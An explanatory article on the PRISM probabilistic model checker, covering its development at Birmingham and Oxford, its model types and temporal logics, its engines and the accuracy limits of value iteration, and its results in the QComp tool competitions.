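# The PRISM probabilistic model checker: design, adoption and use in autonomous systems

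## What PRISM is and how it developed

PRISM is a free, open-source program for probabilistic model checking, a method that uses a mathematical model of a system with random behaviour to calculate how the system will perform. The user supplies the model and a precisely stated requirement. PRISM then computes the probability that the model meets the requirement, or an expected value such as average energy consumption. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker began developing it at the University of Birmingham in the late 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to many subjects, including communication protocols, biological reactions and robots.

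*PRISM 4.0*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, gives the example of a device that may try three times to send a message over an unreliable channel, where each attempt fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all three attempts fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the message arrives with probability 0.999. This calculation is easy to do by hand, but it becomes too complicated once several devices share the channel, wait for random periods before retrying and interfere with each other. PRISM is designed for problems of this kind.

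An engineer could also test the device by running it many times and counting the failures. But if one message in a thousand gets lost, a series of 1,000 independent tests still has about a 37% chance of showing no loss. Model checking avoids sampling by automatically and exhaustively checking whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a formally stated property. In its ordinary form, it gives a yes-or-no answer. If the property is that the message always arrives within three attempts, the answer is no, because three failures in a row are possible. This is not much use, since the answer is the same for a good channel and a terrible one. Probabilistic model checking also accounts for how likely each possibility is, and gives the probability that the message arrives within three attempts, which is 0.999.

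However, PRISM calculates this number from a model, while testing exercises the real device. If the real channel loses one attempt in five, the true figure is 0.992, and PRISM's calculation would not reveal that the model was wrong.

### Models, strategies and requirements

PRISM supports many types of model, of which three are the most common, according to the PRISM manual.

A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC) is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next at each step. For example, the message sender moves from "sending" to "delivered" with probability 0.9 and to "try again" with probability 0.1. The next state depends only on the current one, so any relevant history, such as the number of attempts so far, must be part of the state.

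In a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC), the moves happen after random, exponentially distributed delays. For example, if a server fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). For a server that fails on average once every 1,000 hours, this is about 9.5% for the first 100 hours. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a server that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This makes it a poor model for parts that wear out, but often a good one for jobs arriving in a queue or sudden component failures. Hinton, Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggested these two uses in *PRISM*, their 2006 paper on the tool.

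A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. In each state someone or something chooses an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. Suppose the sender can choose at each attempt between a channel that fails with probability 0.1 and one that fails with probability 0.3. Always choosing the better channel delivers the message with probability 0.999, always choosing the worse one delivers it with probability 0.973, and any mixture falls in between. Because the probability depends on the choices, PRISM computes the minimum and maximum over all possible ways of making them.

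If an attacker or a scheduler outside the designer's control makes the choices, the designer can rely only on the minimum. If the designer makes them, the maximum is the best that any design could achieve.

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions in an MDP. Researchers in AI planning usually call it a policy, and older PRISM papers call it an adversary. A simple strategy is to always use the better channel, while a more elaborate one might depend on how many attempts remain or how much charge the battery has. PRISM can compute both the maximum or minimum value and a strategy that achieves it, so users can also use the tool to find a good control rule when they have no finished design to check. One question in the PRISM manual is how to maximise the probability of reaching a goal location while avoiding hazards.

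Users state requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. It has operators for ideas such as "eventually" and "until", often with a deadline. For the message sender, with one step per attempt, the question in PRISM's notation is:

`P=? [ F<=3 "delivered" ]`

Here `F` stands for "eventually", `<=3` limits it to three steps, and `P=?` asks for the probability. With `P>=0.99` in place of `P=?`, the answer would be true or false. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the property is that, with probability 0.9 or more, a process finishes within 200 hours and needs no repairs before then. Much of the notation's value comes from requiring users to state such details exactly, since a phrase like "the process finishes reliably" could mean several things.

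The logic for DTMCs and MDPs is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic). Its counterpart for CTMCs is CSL (continuous stochastic logic), where deadlines are in units of time instead of steps. PRISM's property language includes and extends both.

### From theory to a tool at Birmingham

The theory behind PRISM is older than the software. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to 1980s work on algorithms for computing the probability that a randomised program satisfies a temporal-logic statement. The main aim was to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Such algorithms make some decisions at random, for instance to break a tie between identical computers, and are hard to reason about when several processes run at once. The logic PCTL came next, partly out of interest in the performance and reliability of computer networks, and CSL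 followed in the late 1990s.

In a paper from their Birmingham years, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker remarked that the algorithms had existed since the mid-1980s but that experimental work on tools had begun only recently. A large part of the difficulty was state-space explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as components or variables are added to a model. To address this for PCTL, *Symbolic Model Checking for Probabilistic Processes* (Baier, Clarke and colleagues, 1997) proposed a symbolic method, which stores a large but regular model in compressed form instead of listing its states one by one. Kwiatkowska was one of the five co-authors. *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Processes using MTBDDs and the Kronecker Representation* (de Alfaro, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2000) followed with experimental results. Its co-authors included Norman and Parker, both then at Birmingham.

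Work on PRISM had begun by then. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, date the start of development to 1998. The committee for ETAPS's *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award*, a prize from a group of European software conferences, wrote in 2024 of "the past 25 years", which implies about 1999. The committee was probably rounding, and the developers' date is the better one to use. Parker describes the tool on his personal website, *David Parker*, as originally part of his PhD thesis, which he completed at Birmingham in 2002.

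The first public release was version 1.2, on 17 September 2001, according to the PRISM changelog. *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2001), a paper from the same month, describes support for DTMCs, CTMCs and MDPs, both temporal logics, and three alternative calculation engines. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker had already analysed randomised distributed algorithms, clusters of workstations and wireless cell communication. Version 1.3, in February 2003, introduced the licence PRISM still has, the GNU General Public License, under which anyone may use, change and redistribute the code.

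The PRISM team moved to the University of Oxford in July 2007, according to the PRISM news page. The tool had by then been in development for roughly nine years, so the ETAPS committee was wrong to credit Oxford with all of its development.

Kwiatkowska led the development, according to the Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS*. She had earlier held posts at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and at Leicester. Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska* lists her at Birmingham from 1994 to 2007 and at Oxford since then. Norman was a research fellow at Birmingham from 1998, moved to Oxford in July 2007 and left for the University of Glasgow in November 2009. In *Professor Gethin Norman*, Norman lists a current professorship at Glasgow and a research post at Oxford. Parker also worked at Oxford after the 2007 move, was teaching at Birmingham again by 2012, returned to Oxford in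 September 2022 and now leads PRISM's development. The 2024 history by Kwiatkowska and colleagues names 35 other contributors.

Most of PRISM's funding has been public. Its *Sponsors* page lists the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the European Research Council, the European Commission and DARPA, the US defence research agency. Microsoft Research Cambridge and the British defence company QinetiQ also contributed, and Google paid students to work on the code in three summers between 2013 and 2016. EPSRC's support goes back to PRISM's years at Birmingham, when Norman worked on an EPSRC-funded project to verify randomised distributed algorithms. A European Research Council grant that Kwiatkowska won in 2019 focuses instead on probabilistic reasoning for deep learning.

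### What each release made possible

PRISM handled three types of model in 2001. By 2024, PRISM and PRISM-games, a separate extension for systems with several decision-makers, together handled twelve, according to Kwiatkowska and colleagues. Most major releases let users ask a new kind of question.

Version 2.0, released on 17 March 2004, introduced the `P=?` form. Before that, a requirement had to include a threshold, although version 1.3 had added a way to print the underlying probabilities. Version 2.0 also had a rebuilt graphical interface that could repeat a calculation over a range of values and plot the results. A designer could use this to see how the message sender's chance of delivery rises with each extra attempt.

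Version 3.0, released in July 2006, added rewards and a simulator. A reward is a number attached to a state or a transition, and it can also represent a cost. PRISM computes the expected total over a run, so it can answer questions about energy, time or lost messages. For example, if each attempt by the message sender has a reward of 1, the expected total is the expected number of attempts, 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.11. The simulator generates random runs of a model and estimates the answer from them. It can handle much larger models because it never builds the whole model, but it does not check exhaustively. This makes it closer to testing, applied to the model rather than the device.

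Version 4.0, released on 28 June 2011, added a real-time model type, the probabilistic timed automaton, which combines the choices of an MDP with clocks. In the full version of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' message example, the sender waits between 3 and 5 time units after a failure, with no assumption about how likely each delay in that range is. A probabilistic timed automaton can express this, but a CTMC cannot because it requires a probability distribution for every delay. Version 4.0 also let users extract the strategy that achieves a minimum or maximum in an MDP. Version 4.1, released in December 2012, added support for requirements with several objectives, such as a high chance of delivery together with low energy use.

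Version 4.4, released in July 2017, mainly improved the reliability of results. It introduced interval iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on each result so that the user knows how large the remaining error can be.

Two later releases dealt with incomplete knowledge. Version 4.7 (March 2021) added partially observable MDPs, in which the decision-maker sees only part of the current state, as a robot with poor sensors does. Version 4.8 (July 2023) added interval models, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within given ranges. Interval models partly address the worry about wrong inputs. For example, if the channel's failure probability per attempt is known only to be between 0.05 and 0.15, the message still arrives within three attempts with probability at least 0.9966. This guarantee holds only if the true value is in the range, but a range is usually easier to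 defend than an exact figure.

The most recent releases have focused more on connecting PRISM to other software. Version 4.9, in August 2025, improved the import and export of models, and version 4.10, in January 2026, added a file format that other tools can share. Version 4.11 was released on 9 October 2026 and was still the current version in late November. The PRISM download page lists discounted rewards for DTMCs and MDPs among its changes. With discounting, a reward received k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A system that earns one unit per step forever has an infinite total reward without discounting, but a total of 10 if γ is 0.9. The release also lets users solve MDPs by linear programming in one of PRISM's engines, and export a strategy together with the model that results from following it.

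## How PRISM computes an answer, and how exact it is

### A model in the PRISM language

Consider a sender with two ways of transmitting a message. The "fast" method delivers the message with probability 0.8 and loses it for good with probability 0.2. The "safe" method delivers it with probability 0.5, and otherwise the sender still has the message and can try again. Because the sender chooses a method at each attempt, this is an MDP. In the PRISM language it looks like this:

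```
mdp

module sender
  s : [0..2] init 0;  // 0 = sending, 1 = delivered, 2 = lost

  [fast] s=0 -> 0.8:(s'=1) + 0.2:(s'=2);
  [safe] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
  [done] s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "delivered" = s=1;
rewards "attempts" s=0 : 1; endrewards
```

A model consists of one or more modules, which usually represent the components of a system. Each module has variables, whose values make up its state, and guarded commands, which describe how the state changes. The guard is the condition before the arrow, and a command is available only in states that satisfy it. The possible outcomes follow the arrow, each with a probability and an update, where `s'` means the new value of `s`. The guards of `fast` and `safe` both hold in state 0, so the sender can choose either command there. In a DTMC, PRISM instead picks one of the available commands at random with equal probability. In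 a CTMC, the command whose random delay ends first takes effect.

A module can read the variables of other modules but change only its own. If two modules have commands with the same action name, the commands happen together or not at all, and their probabilities multiply. For example, a receiver module with a `fast` command would take part in every fast transmission, and could block a transmission whenever the command's guard was false. Mistakes in synchronising commands can leave the model in a state where no command can run. PRISM then prints a warning and adds a loop that keeps the model in that state.

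### The best choice depends on the deadline

If the sender has only one attempt, fast is better because it delivers the message with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for safe. With two attempts, fast still gives 0.8 because it never allows a second try. Safe delivers the message on the first attempt with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves one attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if the sender uses fast, for a total of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. With three attempts, starting with safe gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The best strategy is therefore to use safe until the last attempt and then switch to fast.

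Without a deadline, the maximum probability of success is 1, because a sender that always chooses the safe action has probability 0 of failing forever. The minimum is 0.8, reached by choosing the fast action immediately, because any safe attempt before it only raises the probability of success.

The strategy for a deadline must track the attempts left, while the strategy without one takes the same action every time. More generally, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that a strategy without memory or randomness is enough to optimise the probability of reaching a target, but that more complex requirements can need memory.

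### Requirements in PCTL and CSL

The main operator of PCTL is `P` with a bound, as in `P>=0.8 [ ... ]`. The brackets contain a statement about a path, meaning one possible run of the model. PCTL has three basic kinds:

- `X a` (next): `a` holds in the next state.
- `a U b` (until): `b` holds at some point, and `a` holds in every state before that.
- `a U<=k b` (bounded until): the same, with `b` holding within `k` steps.

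"Eventually b", written `F b`, is short for `true U b`, and "always a", written `G a`, means that `a` never fails.

In an MDP, `P>=p` requires the probability to be at least p under every strategy. For the sender, `P>=0.8 [ F "delivered" ]` is true, but `P>=0.9 [ F "delivered" ]` is false, even though one strategy achieves probability 1. MDP queries use `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?` instead of `P=?`.

One `P` statement can appear inside another. In an example from the PRISM manual, a state counts as safe if the probability of returning to base within 10 time units is at least 0.99, and PRISM computes the probability that the system stays in safe states forever. PRISM also accepts linear temporal logic (LTL), which can combine operators within one path, as in `G F "send"`, "a message is sent infinitely often". According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the worst-case computing time is doubly exponential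 in the length of an LTL formula, but linear when the formula has no such combinations. In both cases it is polynomial in the size of the model.

The `R` operator is used to query expected rewards. The sender's model gives a reward of 1 for each attempt, so `Rmin=? [ F "delivered" ]` is the smallest expected number of attempts until delivery. The answer is 2, achieved by always choosing the safe option. PRISM defines the expected reward as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching the target, which rules out the fast option even though it needs only 1 attempt. `Rmax=?` is infinite by the same definition. Other forms of `R` cover the reward collected up to a deadline, the reward at a given moment and the long-run average.

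For a part that fails at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the CSL query `P=? [ F<=10 "failed" ]` returns the probability of failure within 10 hours, which is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. CSL also has a steady-state operator, `S`, for long-run probabilities. If the part is repaired at a rate of 2 per hour, `S=? [ "failed" ]` returns 0.1 / (0.1 + 2), so the part is out of order about 4.8% of the time.

PRISM's standard method for deadlines in a CTMC is uniformisation, which replaces the CTMC with a DTMC that takes a step at each tick of a random clock. The clock's average rate must be at least as high as the fastest rate at which the model leaves any state. For the part without repairs, the clock could tick 0.2 times per hour on average, with each tick breaking a working part with probability 0.5. The number of ticks in 10 hours then has a Poisson distribution with mean 2. PRISM calculates the chance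 of failure after 0, 1, 2 and more ticks, weights each by the probability of that many ticks, and stops when the remaining terms are negligible. The sum is again 1 − e^(−1). The amount of computation grows with the fastest rate in the model. In one of the manual's examples, a server moves between stations at rate 200 while jobs arrive at rate 0.5, so a deadline of 100 time units requires about 20,000 ticks.

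### From the model to a number

PRISM first builds the model by starting at the initial state, following every available command, and repeating this for each new state until it finds no more. This excludes states that the variables allow but the system can never reach.

Next, a graph search finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1. For the sender's maximum, this search can find both values, which are 0 for "lost" and 1 for "sending" because of the safe method. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so it is unaffected by rounding errors, or by errors in the modeller's estimates that leave the same transitions possible. For example, the sender's maximum would still be 1 if each safe attempt succeeded with probability 0.01.

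The remaining states need numerical work. In a Markov chain, the value of each state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by probability, which gives a system of linear equations. In an MDP, each state takes the largest or smallest such average over its actions:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

PRISM's default method for MDPs is value iteration, which repeatedly applies this equation to every state. The calculation that produced 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 was value iteration by hand. When the deadline is k steps, k rounds give the exact answer, apart from rounding error. If there is no deadline, PRISM needs a rule for when to stop iterating.

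### Storing large models

A model's transition probabilities form a table with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Three of PRISM's four main engines build this table as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD). The diagram encodes states as strings of bits, and looking up an entry means testing one bit at a time until reaching the probability. The diagram stores identical parts only once, which saves memory.

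The table for "nothing changes" over 20 bits has more than a million rows, but the diagram needs only three test nodes per bit, or 60 in all, to check that each new bit equals the old one. Large models contain many such tables, because when one component moves, the others usually stay as they are. The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of the tests. If the diagram tested all 20 old bits before the first new one, it would need over a million nodes to record their values. For a similar reason, the PRISM manual advises users to declare closely related variables near each other.

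The engines differ in how they store the model and the value of each state:

| Engine | Model | Values | Works best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTBDD | Decision diagram | Decision diagram | Very large, regular models with few distinct probabilities |
| Sparse | Decision diagram, converted to a list of non-zero entries | Array | Models that fit in memory, when speed matters |
| Hybrid (default) | Mostly decision diagram | Array | A compromise between memory and speed |
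| Explicit | List of non-zero entries from the start | Array | Irregular models, and several newer model types |

None of this removes state-space explosion. One sender has 3 states, so n independent senders have 3^n states, which is about 43 million for 16 senders and 850 billion for 25. According to the manual, the hybrid engine can normally handle 10^7 to 10^8 states on a typical PC, and the MTBDD engine has handled 10^10 or 10^11 on some case studies. Even when the model is compact, PRISM must also store a value for every state. At 8 bytes per value, an array for 10^10 states takes 80 gigabytes. A decision diagram can store the values in less space only if many states share the same value, and often they don't.

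If a model is too large to solve numerically, PRISM can estimate the probability by simulation. One of its methods needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) random runs to get within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 26,500 runs, however many states the model has. But each further decimal place takes 100 times as many runs, and simulation does not suit MDPs. When PRISM simulates an MDP, it resolves each nondeterministic choice at random, so for the sender without a deadline it would estimate about 0.87, which is neither the minimum nor the maximum probability.

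### Adding clocks

In the probabilistic timed automata of PRISM 4.0, all clocks advance at the same rate. Commands can test or reset a clock, and an invariant limits how long the system may stay in a state. In the message example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, each transmission takes 1 to 2 time units and fails with probability 0.1, after which the sender waits 3 to 5 units before trying again. For delivery within 6 units, PRISM would compute a maximum probability of 0.99 and a minimum of 0.9. The maximum comes from the shortest possible delays, which let the second attempt end at time 5. With the longest possible delays, the second attempt ends at time 9, so only the first counts.

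Clocks take real values, so the model has infinitely many states and PRISM cannot list them. Its default method, abstraction refinement, groups states whose clocks satisfy the same constraints, such as "between 3 and 5", and analyses the resulting coarse model. This coarse model is a stochastic game in which one player makes the original model's choices and the other makes those introduced by the grouping. Because grouping loses detail, the analysis gives a lower and an upper bound instead of a single answer. If the bounds are too far apart, PRISM splits some groups and repeats the analysis.

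Another method, digital clocks, lets time advance only in whole units, which turns the problem into an ordinary finite MDP. It cannot handle strict comparisons such as x < 5, but it is the only one of PRISM's methods for these models that supports expected rewards.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

By default, PRISM ends value iteration when the largest relative change between two rounds falls below 10^(−6). The main theoretical objection to PRISM's results is that the estimate can be changing this slowly while still far from the true value.

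Suppose a state has one action, which reaches the goal with probability 0.001, fails permanently with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. Success and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. Starting from 0, the estimate after n rounds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.998^n). The relative change falls below the threshold of 10^(−6) after about 3,800 rounds, when the estimate is 0.49975. The relative error is then 5 × 10^(−4), or 500 times the threshold. A user who asked whether the probability is at least 0.5 would get the wrong answer.

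These figures are for plain value iteration. If the model were a Markov chain, PRISM's default method for linear equations would solve this simple loop at once. But if the loop alternated between two such states, that method would be just as slow as value iteration.

The error grows as convergence slows. If success and failure each have probability 0.00001 per round, the rule stops after about 150,000 rounds with a relative error of nearly 5%. PRISM's default settings give some protection by reporting an error if the method has not stopped after 10,000 rounds, but users with slowly converging models have a reason to raise that limit. The absolute version of the rule, which PRISM also offers, can produce much larger errors. If both probabilities are 0.0000005, the first round changes the estimate by less than 10^(−6), so the method stops immediately with an answer close to 0. Kohlen, Schäffeler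 and colleagues (2025) write in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that value iteration with such rules can "produce arbitrarily wrong results for certain inputs".

### Interval iteration and exact arithmetic

Interval iteration runs the same updates from two starting points, 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. In the example with probabilities of 0.001, the interval is still 0.49975 to 0.50025 after 3,800 rounds, and the relative gap reaches 10^(−6) after about 7,250. Since each round updates both bounds, this is nearly four times the work of value iteration.

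The method must first find groups of states where the system can remain indefinitely and merge them. Otherwise, the upper estimate may never come down to the true value. Suppose a sender can only use fast or wait, and waiting changes nothing. The true maximum is 0.8, but the upper estimate would stay at 1 forever, because waiting always seems to preserve it. Expected rewards have no natural upper limit like 1, so PRISM also has to compute a starting upper bound for them.

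PRISM users must switch on interval iteration with `-ii`. In the manual for version 4.11, value iteration is still the default for MDPs, with the relative threshold of 10^(−6). However, PRISM now usually prints an indication of accuracy with each result. In the manual's example, where the true probability is 1/6, interval iteration returns 0.16666669 with a guaranteed error of at most 1.2 × 10^(−7), while value iteration returns 0.16666651 with an error of 1.2 × 10^(−6), marked "estimated". Both results are within their stated errors. But the estimate comes from the convergence check itself, so it is least reliable for models that converge slowly, which are the ones where users most need it.

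PRISM can also calculate with exact fractions and return 1/6 itself. This is the safest way to compare a probability with a threshold it may exactly equal, but it works only for relatively small models and some types of property. The `-exact` switch turns this mode on. The manual's example uses `-ex`, which selects the explicit engine instead.

An implementation of a sound algorithm can still have rounding errors and programming mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues addressed both by writing a version of interval iteration with a computer-checked proof that its bounds are correct. Their code always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding can widen the interval but never exclude the true value. They built it into mcsta, another model checker, and ran it on 49 benchmark problems with between 10^6 and 10^8 states. It was about as fast as the unverified versions, and the bounds came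 within 10^(−6) of each other on every problem. The proof does not cover the code that reads the model and merges states beforehand.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check the answer instead of the program. In the slow example, suppose a tool reports 0.50025 as an upper bound. One more update gives 0.001 + 0.998 × 0.50025 = 0.5002495. Because this is no higher than the reported figure, a standard theorem guarantees that the bound is correct. A false upper bound of 0.49 fails the test because the update raises it to 0.49002. Lower bounds need extra evidence that the goal is reachable, because a state that only loops back to itself would pass the test with any number.

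Chatterjee and colleagues added these certificates to the model checker Storm and wrote a formally verified program to check them. Neither project verified PRISM's own code, but Chatterjee and colleagues also certified reference results for a public collection of benchmark models, which PRISM's developers can compare with PRISM's results.

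## Tests against other tools, and records of use

### The QComp competitions of 2019 and 2020

PRISM's closest rival is Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker in development since 2012. Its core is written in C++ for speed, and users can control Storm from Python. Another rival, mcsta, is part of the Modest Toolset and can keep parts of a very large model on disk. A fourth general-purpose tool, ePMC, has a small core that researchers extend with plugins.

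The developers of these tools have compared them in QComp, a series of competitions billed as friendly. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports the first, which had 100 benchmark instances, each a model of fixed size with one question about it. The organisers ran every tool on the same desktop computer, with 12 GB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per instance. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of a reference value.

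The 2020 competition used the same instances and computer, but had separate tracks for different standards of accuracy. In *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues describe a track in which tools had to guarantee a relative error of at most 10^(−6). PRISM used interval iteration for Markov chains and MDPs in that track. Another track kept the 2019 standard, which allowed ordinary value iteration even though it can stop too early.

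The table shows how many instances each tool solved, out of those that all the tools in the row supported:

| Test | Shared instances | PRISM | Storm | mcsta | ePMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, default settings | 43 | 39 | 37 | 31 | 28 |
| 2019, settings tuned to each instance | 43 | 41 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| 2020, no guarantee needed, default | 41 | 38 | 41 | 30 | 26 |
| 2020, guaranteed bound, default | 43 | 36 | 42 | 33 | – |
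| 2020, guaranteed bound, tuned | 43 | 38 | 42 | 34 | – |

In 2019, PRISM was slightly ahead of Storm with default settings and slightly behind with tuned ones. Tuning PRISM usually meant switching from the hybrid engine to the sparse one, or to the MTBDD engine for larger, regular models. The developers could only find the best settings by trying every engine beforehand. Hahn and colleagues point out that normal users cannot be expected to do this, so the default results are a better guide to what a user would have experienced.

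By 2020, Storm could choose an engine automatically, based on features of the model such as the number of parallel components. This explains most of its lead that year. Without automatic choice, Storm solved 36 of the 43 instances in the guaranteed track, as many as PRISM. But PRISM solved only 38 even when its developers picked the settings by hand, so a better automatic choice alone would not have let it match Storm.

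The counts do not distinguish a wrong answer from an error message, although a wrong answer is much worse for the user. The 2019 set included a model on which value iteration is known to fail. With default settings, Storm, mcsta and ePMC returned incorrect results for such instances, while PRISM reached its limit of 10,000 rounds and reported an error.

### Why PRISM solved fewer of the full 100

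PRISM's results look much weaker over all 100 instances. In the 2020 track without guarantees, it solved 54, compared with 62 for mcsta and 86 for Storm, mainly because it reads only models in its own language. The other two also read JANI, a shared format in which all 100 instances were available. PRISM also does not support Markov automata, which combine the choices of an MDP with the random delays of a CTMC and made up 20 of the instances. In 2019 it could attempt only 58 of the 100.

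The lower count matters much more to someone who already has a model in JANI than to someone about to write a model from scratch, unless the new model needs to be a Markov automaton.

Simulation did well when the accuracy requirement was loose. One 2020 track allowed errors of up to 5%, with 95% confidence. On the Markov chains in that track, the Modest Toolset's simulator, modes, solved 27 instances and PRISM solved 22. Modes solved more than 20 of its instances in a few seconds each. When the permitted error was 0.1%, modes solved 19 and PRISM, which could now use methods without guarantees, solved 24.

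### Usability, and the limits of the competitions

Hahn and colleagues also compared how easy the tools were to use, and wrote that the most usable "is clearly PRISM". They cited its extensive online documentation, graphical interface, and ready-made downloads for all major platforms that need only Java. Storm had no Windows version, and its default installation was a long build from source code with many dependencies. They based this judgement on descriptions submitted by the developers, so it compares the tools' features rather than how well people managed to use them.

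The competitors wrote both reports, with Parker as a co-author alongside developers of Storm and mcsta. This shared authorship makes it unlikely that the text favours one tool. The choice of problems is a bigger concern, because each team proposed instances, the organisers chose among them, and the teams knew the final list before they submitted their settings.

Many of the larger models came from PRISM's own benchmark suite. According to Budde and colleagues, these models suit decision diagrams better than typical ones, so for the competition PRISM's developers lowered the model size at which the tool switched to its MTBDD engine. The shared instances also had to be written in PRISM's language. All this probably made PRISM look somewhat better than it would have on models from new users.

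### Performance since 2020

These results are dated. PRISM entered the 2020 competition with version 4.6, and PRISM, Storm and mcsta have all changed since then. The next competition, QComp 2023, did not repeat the test. Its report, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), covers harder kinds of problem, for which tools were less mature.

One test in the report had 46 questions with several objectives, such as whether a single strategy can meet targets for both safety and cost. Storm was faster than PRISM, and PRISM was somewhat faster than ePMC. But the three tools disagreed on 12 of the answers while using the same basic method, which matters more than the difference in speed to someone relying on those answers. The report kept these 12 questions in the timing results because it was hard to tell which answer was right.

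For partially observable MDPs, the report used a different problem for each tool because the tools' methods differed too much for a fair direct comparison. PRISM's problem was a small robot-style grid, of length 4, in which moves could fail. PRISM approximates the decision-maker's uncertainty with a finite set of points, and a finer set generally gave tighter bounds but took much longer. At resolutions above 11, PRISM exceeded either the one-hour time limit or the 32 GB memory limit.

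*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment that compared algorithms for MDPs using only Storm and mcsta, not PRISM. No single algorithm was best. On the main set of 80 instances, switching between the two tools' versions of the same algorithm could matter about as much as switching algorithms.

They also repeated some tests on nine machines. The general trends held, but it was not uncommon for two algorithms to differ by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another, for more than ten instances. They recommend using several machines unless the differences are very large or the benchmark set is big enough. QComp used one machine and only about half as many shared instances. Counting solved instances is less sensitive to hardware than comparing running times, but PRISM's lead of 39 to 37 in 2019 is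 too small to mean much.

Storm has a better reputation for speed than PRISM. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by Storm researchers, says that Storm "has long excelled in performance" and cites earlier work in support. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) says that Storm's algorithms "tend to be faster", but the comparison is with mcsta rather than PRISM, and the evidence is from the 2020 competition. Storm is probably still faster than PRISM on many problems, though none of these recent papers measures by how much. Storm reads PRISM models, so a user with a slow model can often try both.

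### Downloads, papers and awards

PRISM's developers reported 10,000 downloads by March 2008, 25,000 by 2012 and 50,000 by November 2015. Downloads averaged about 1,500 a year from the first public release in 2001 to March 2008, and about 5,200 a year from then until late 2015. Interest clearly grew, but the latest figure is 11 years old.

Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of users. One person may download every new version, and a class of 50 students may account for 50 downloads in a week and never open the program again. But a laboratory may install one copy for everyone, which counts as a single download.

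The developers' bibliography listed more than 850 related papers by 2024, which shows sustained interest among researchers over more than two decades. But "related" is a broad term, and a paper can mention PRISM without reporting a deployment. The QComp reports, for example, discuss PRISM at length but only test it on benchmarks. A paper may also analyse a realistic model of a system without the system's builders ever seeing the result. Finding out how many organisations rely on PRISM would require sorting the papers by how they used it, then checking what happened afterwards.

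Two awards are better evidence of how other specialists see the tool, because outside committees chose the winners. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker received the Haifa Verification Conference's award in 2016 for their work on PRISM, and the ETAPS Test-of-Time Tool Award in 2024. The ETAPS award is explicitly for tools that have lasted, and PRISM's longevity is a greater strength than its speed. But both awards come from the research community that builds and studies such tools, so they provide little evidence of use in industry.

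PRISM's developers have also taught it in lecture courses, tutorials and summer schools, and its website has material for self-study. Students learn probabilistic model checking as well as PRISM itself, and some will later use a different tool.

Other researchers have also built software on top of PRISM. PET, a model checker that explores only the important parts of a model, uses PRISM's code to read and explore models. STAMINA reduces CTMCs with extremely large or infinite state spaces to a finite size and can pass the result to PRISM. MultiGain extends PRISM to handle several long-run averages at once. These projects are few, and all are research tools, but building on PRISM is a stronger commitment than downloading or citing it.

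### A language that rival tools read

PRISM's influence is clearest in its modelling language. Andriushchenko and colleagues call the language a de facto standard for probabilistic modelling in their paper on UMB. Parker is a co-author, but so are developers of the competing tools Storm and mcsta, who have no obvious reason to favour PRISM. In the 2019 benchmarks, Storm, mcsta and ePMC all supported 58 of the 100 instances, and 43 of those 58 were in the PRISM language.

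Someone following the Storm tutorial learns PRISM's notation without running PRISM. In its example, Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players try to collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. They provide a version of the model in the PRISM language and ask for the best chance of winning with `Pmax=? [F "PlayersWon"]`, in the property notation that they too call the de facto standard. Storm calculates the answer as about 0.63.

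However, the tutorial begins with a version written in Python, using the Stormvogel library. Volk and colleagues recommend this as a quick way to build models in a familiar language, without the steeper learning curve of a specialised one. If new users come to prefer Python, PRISM's language may become less central, even if tools still read it.

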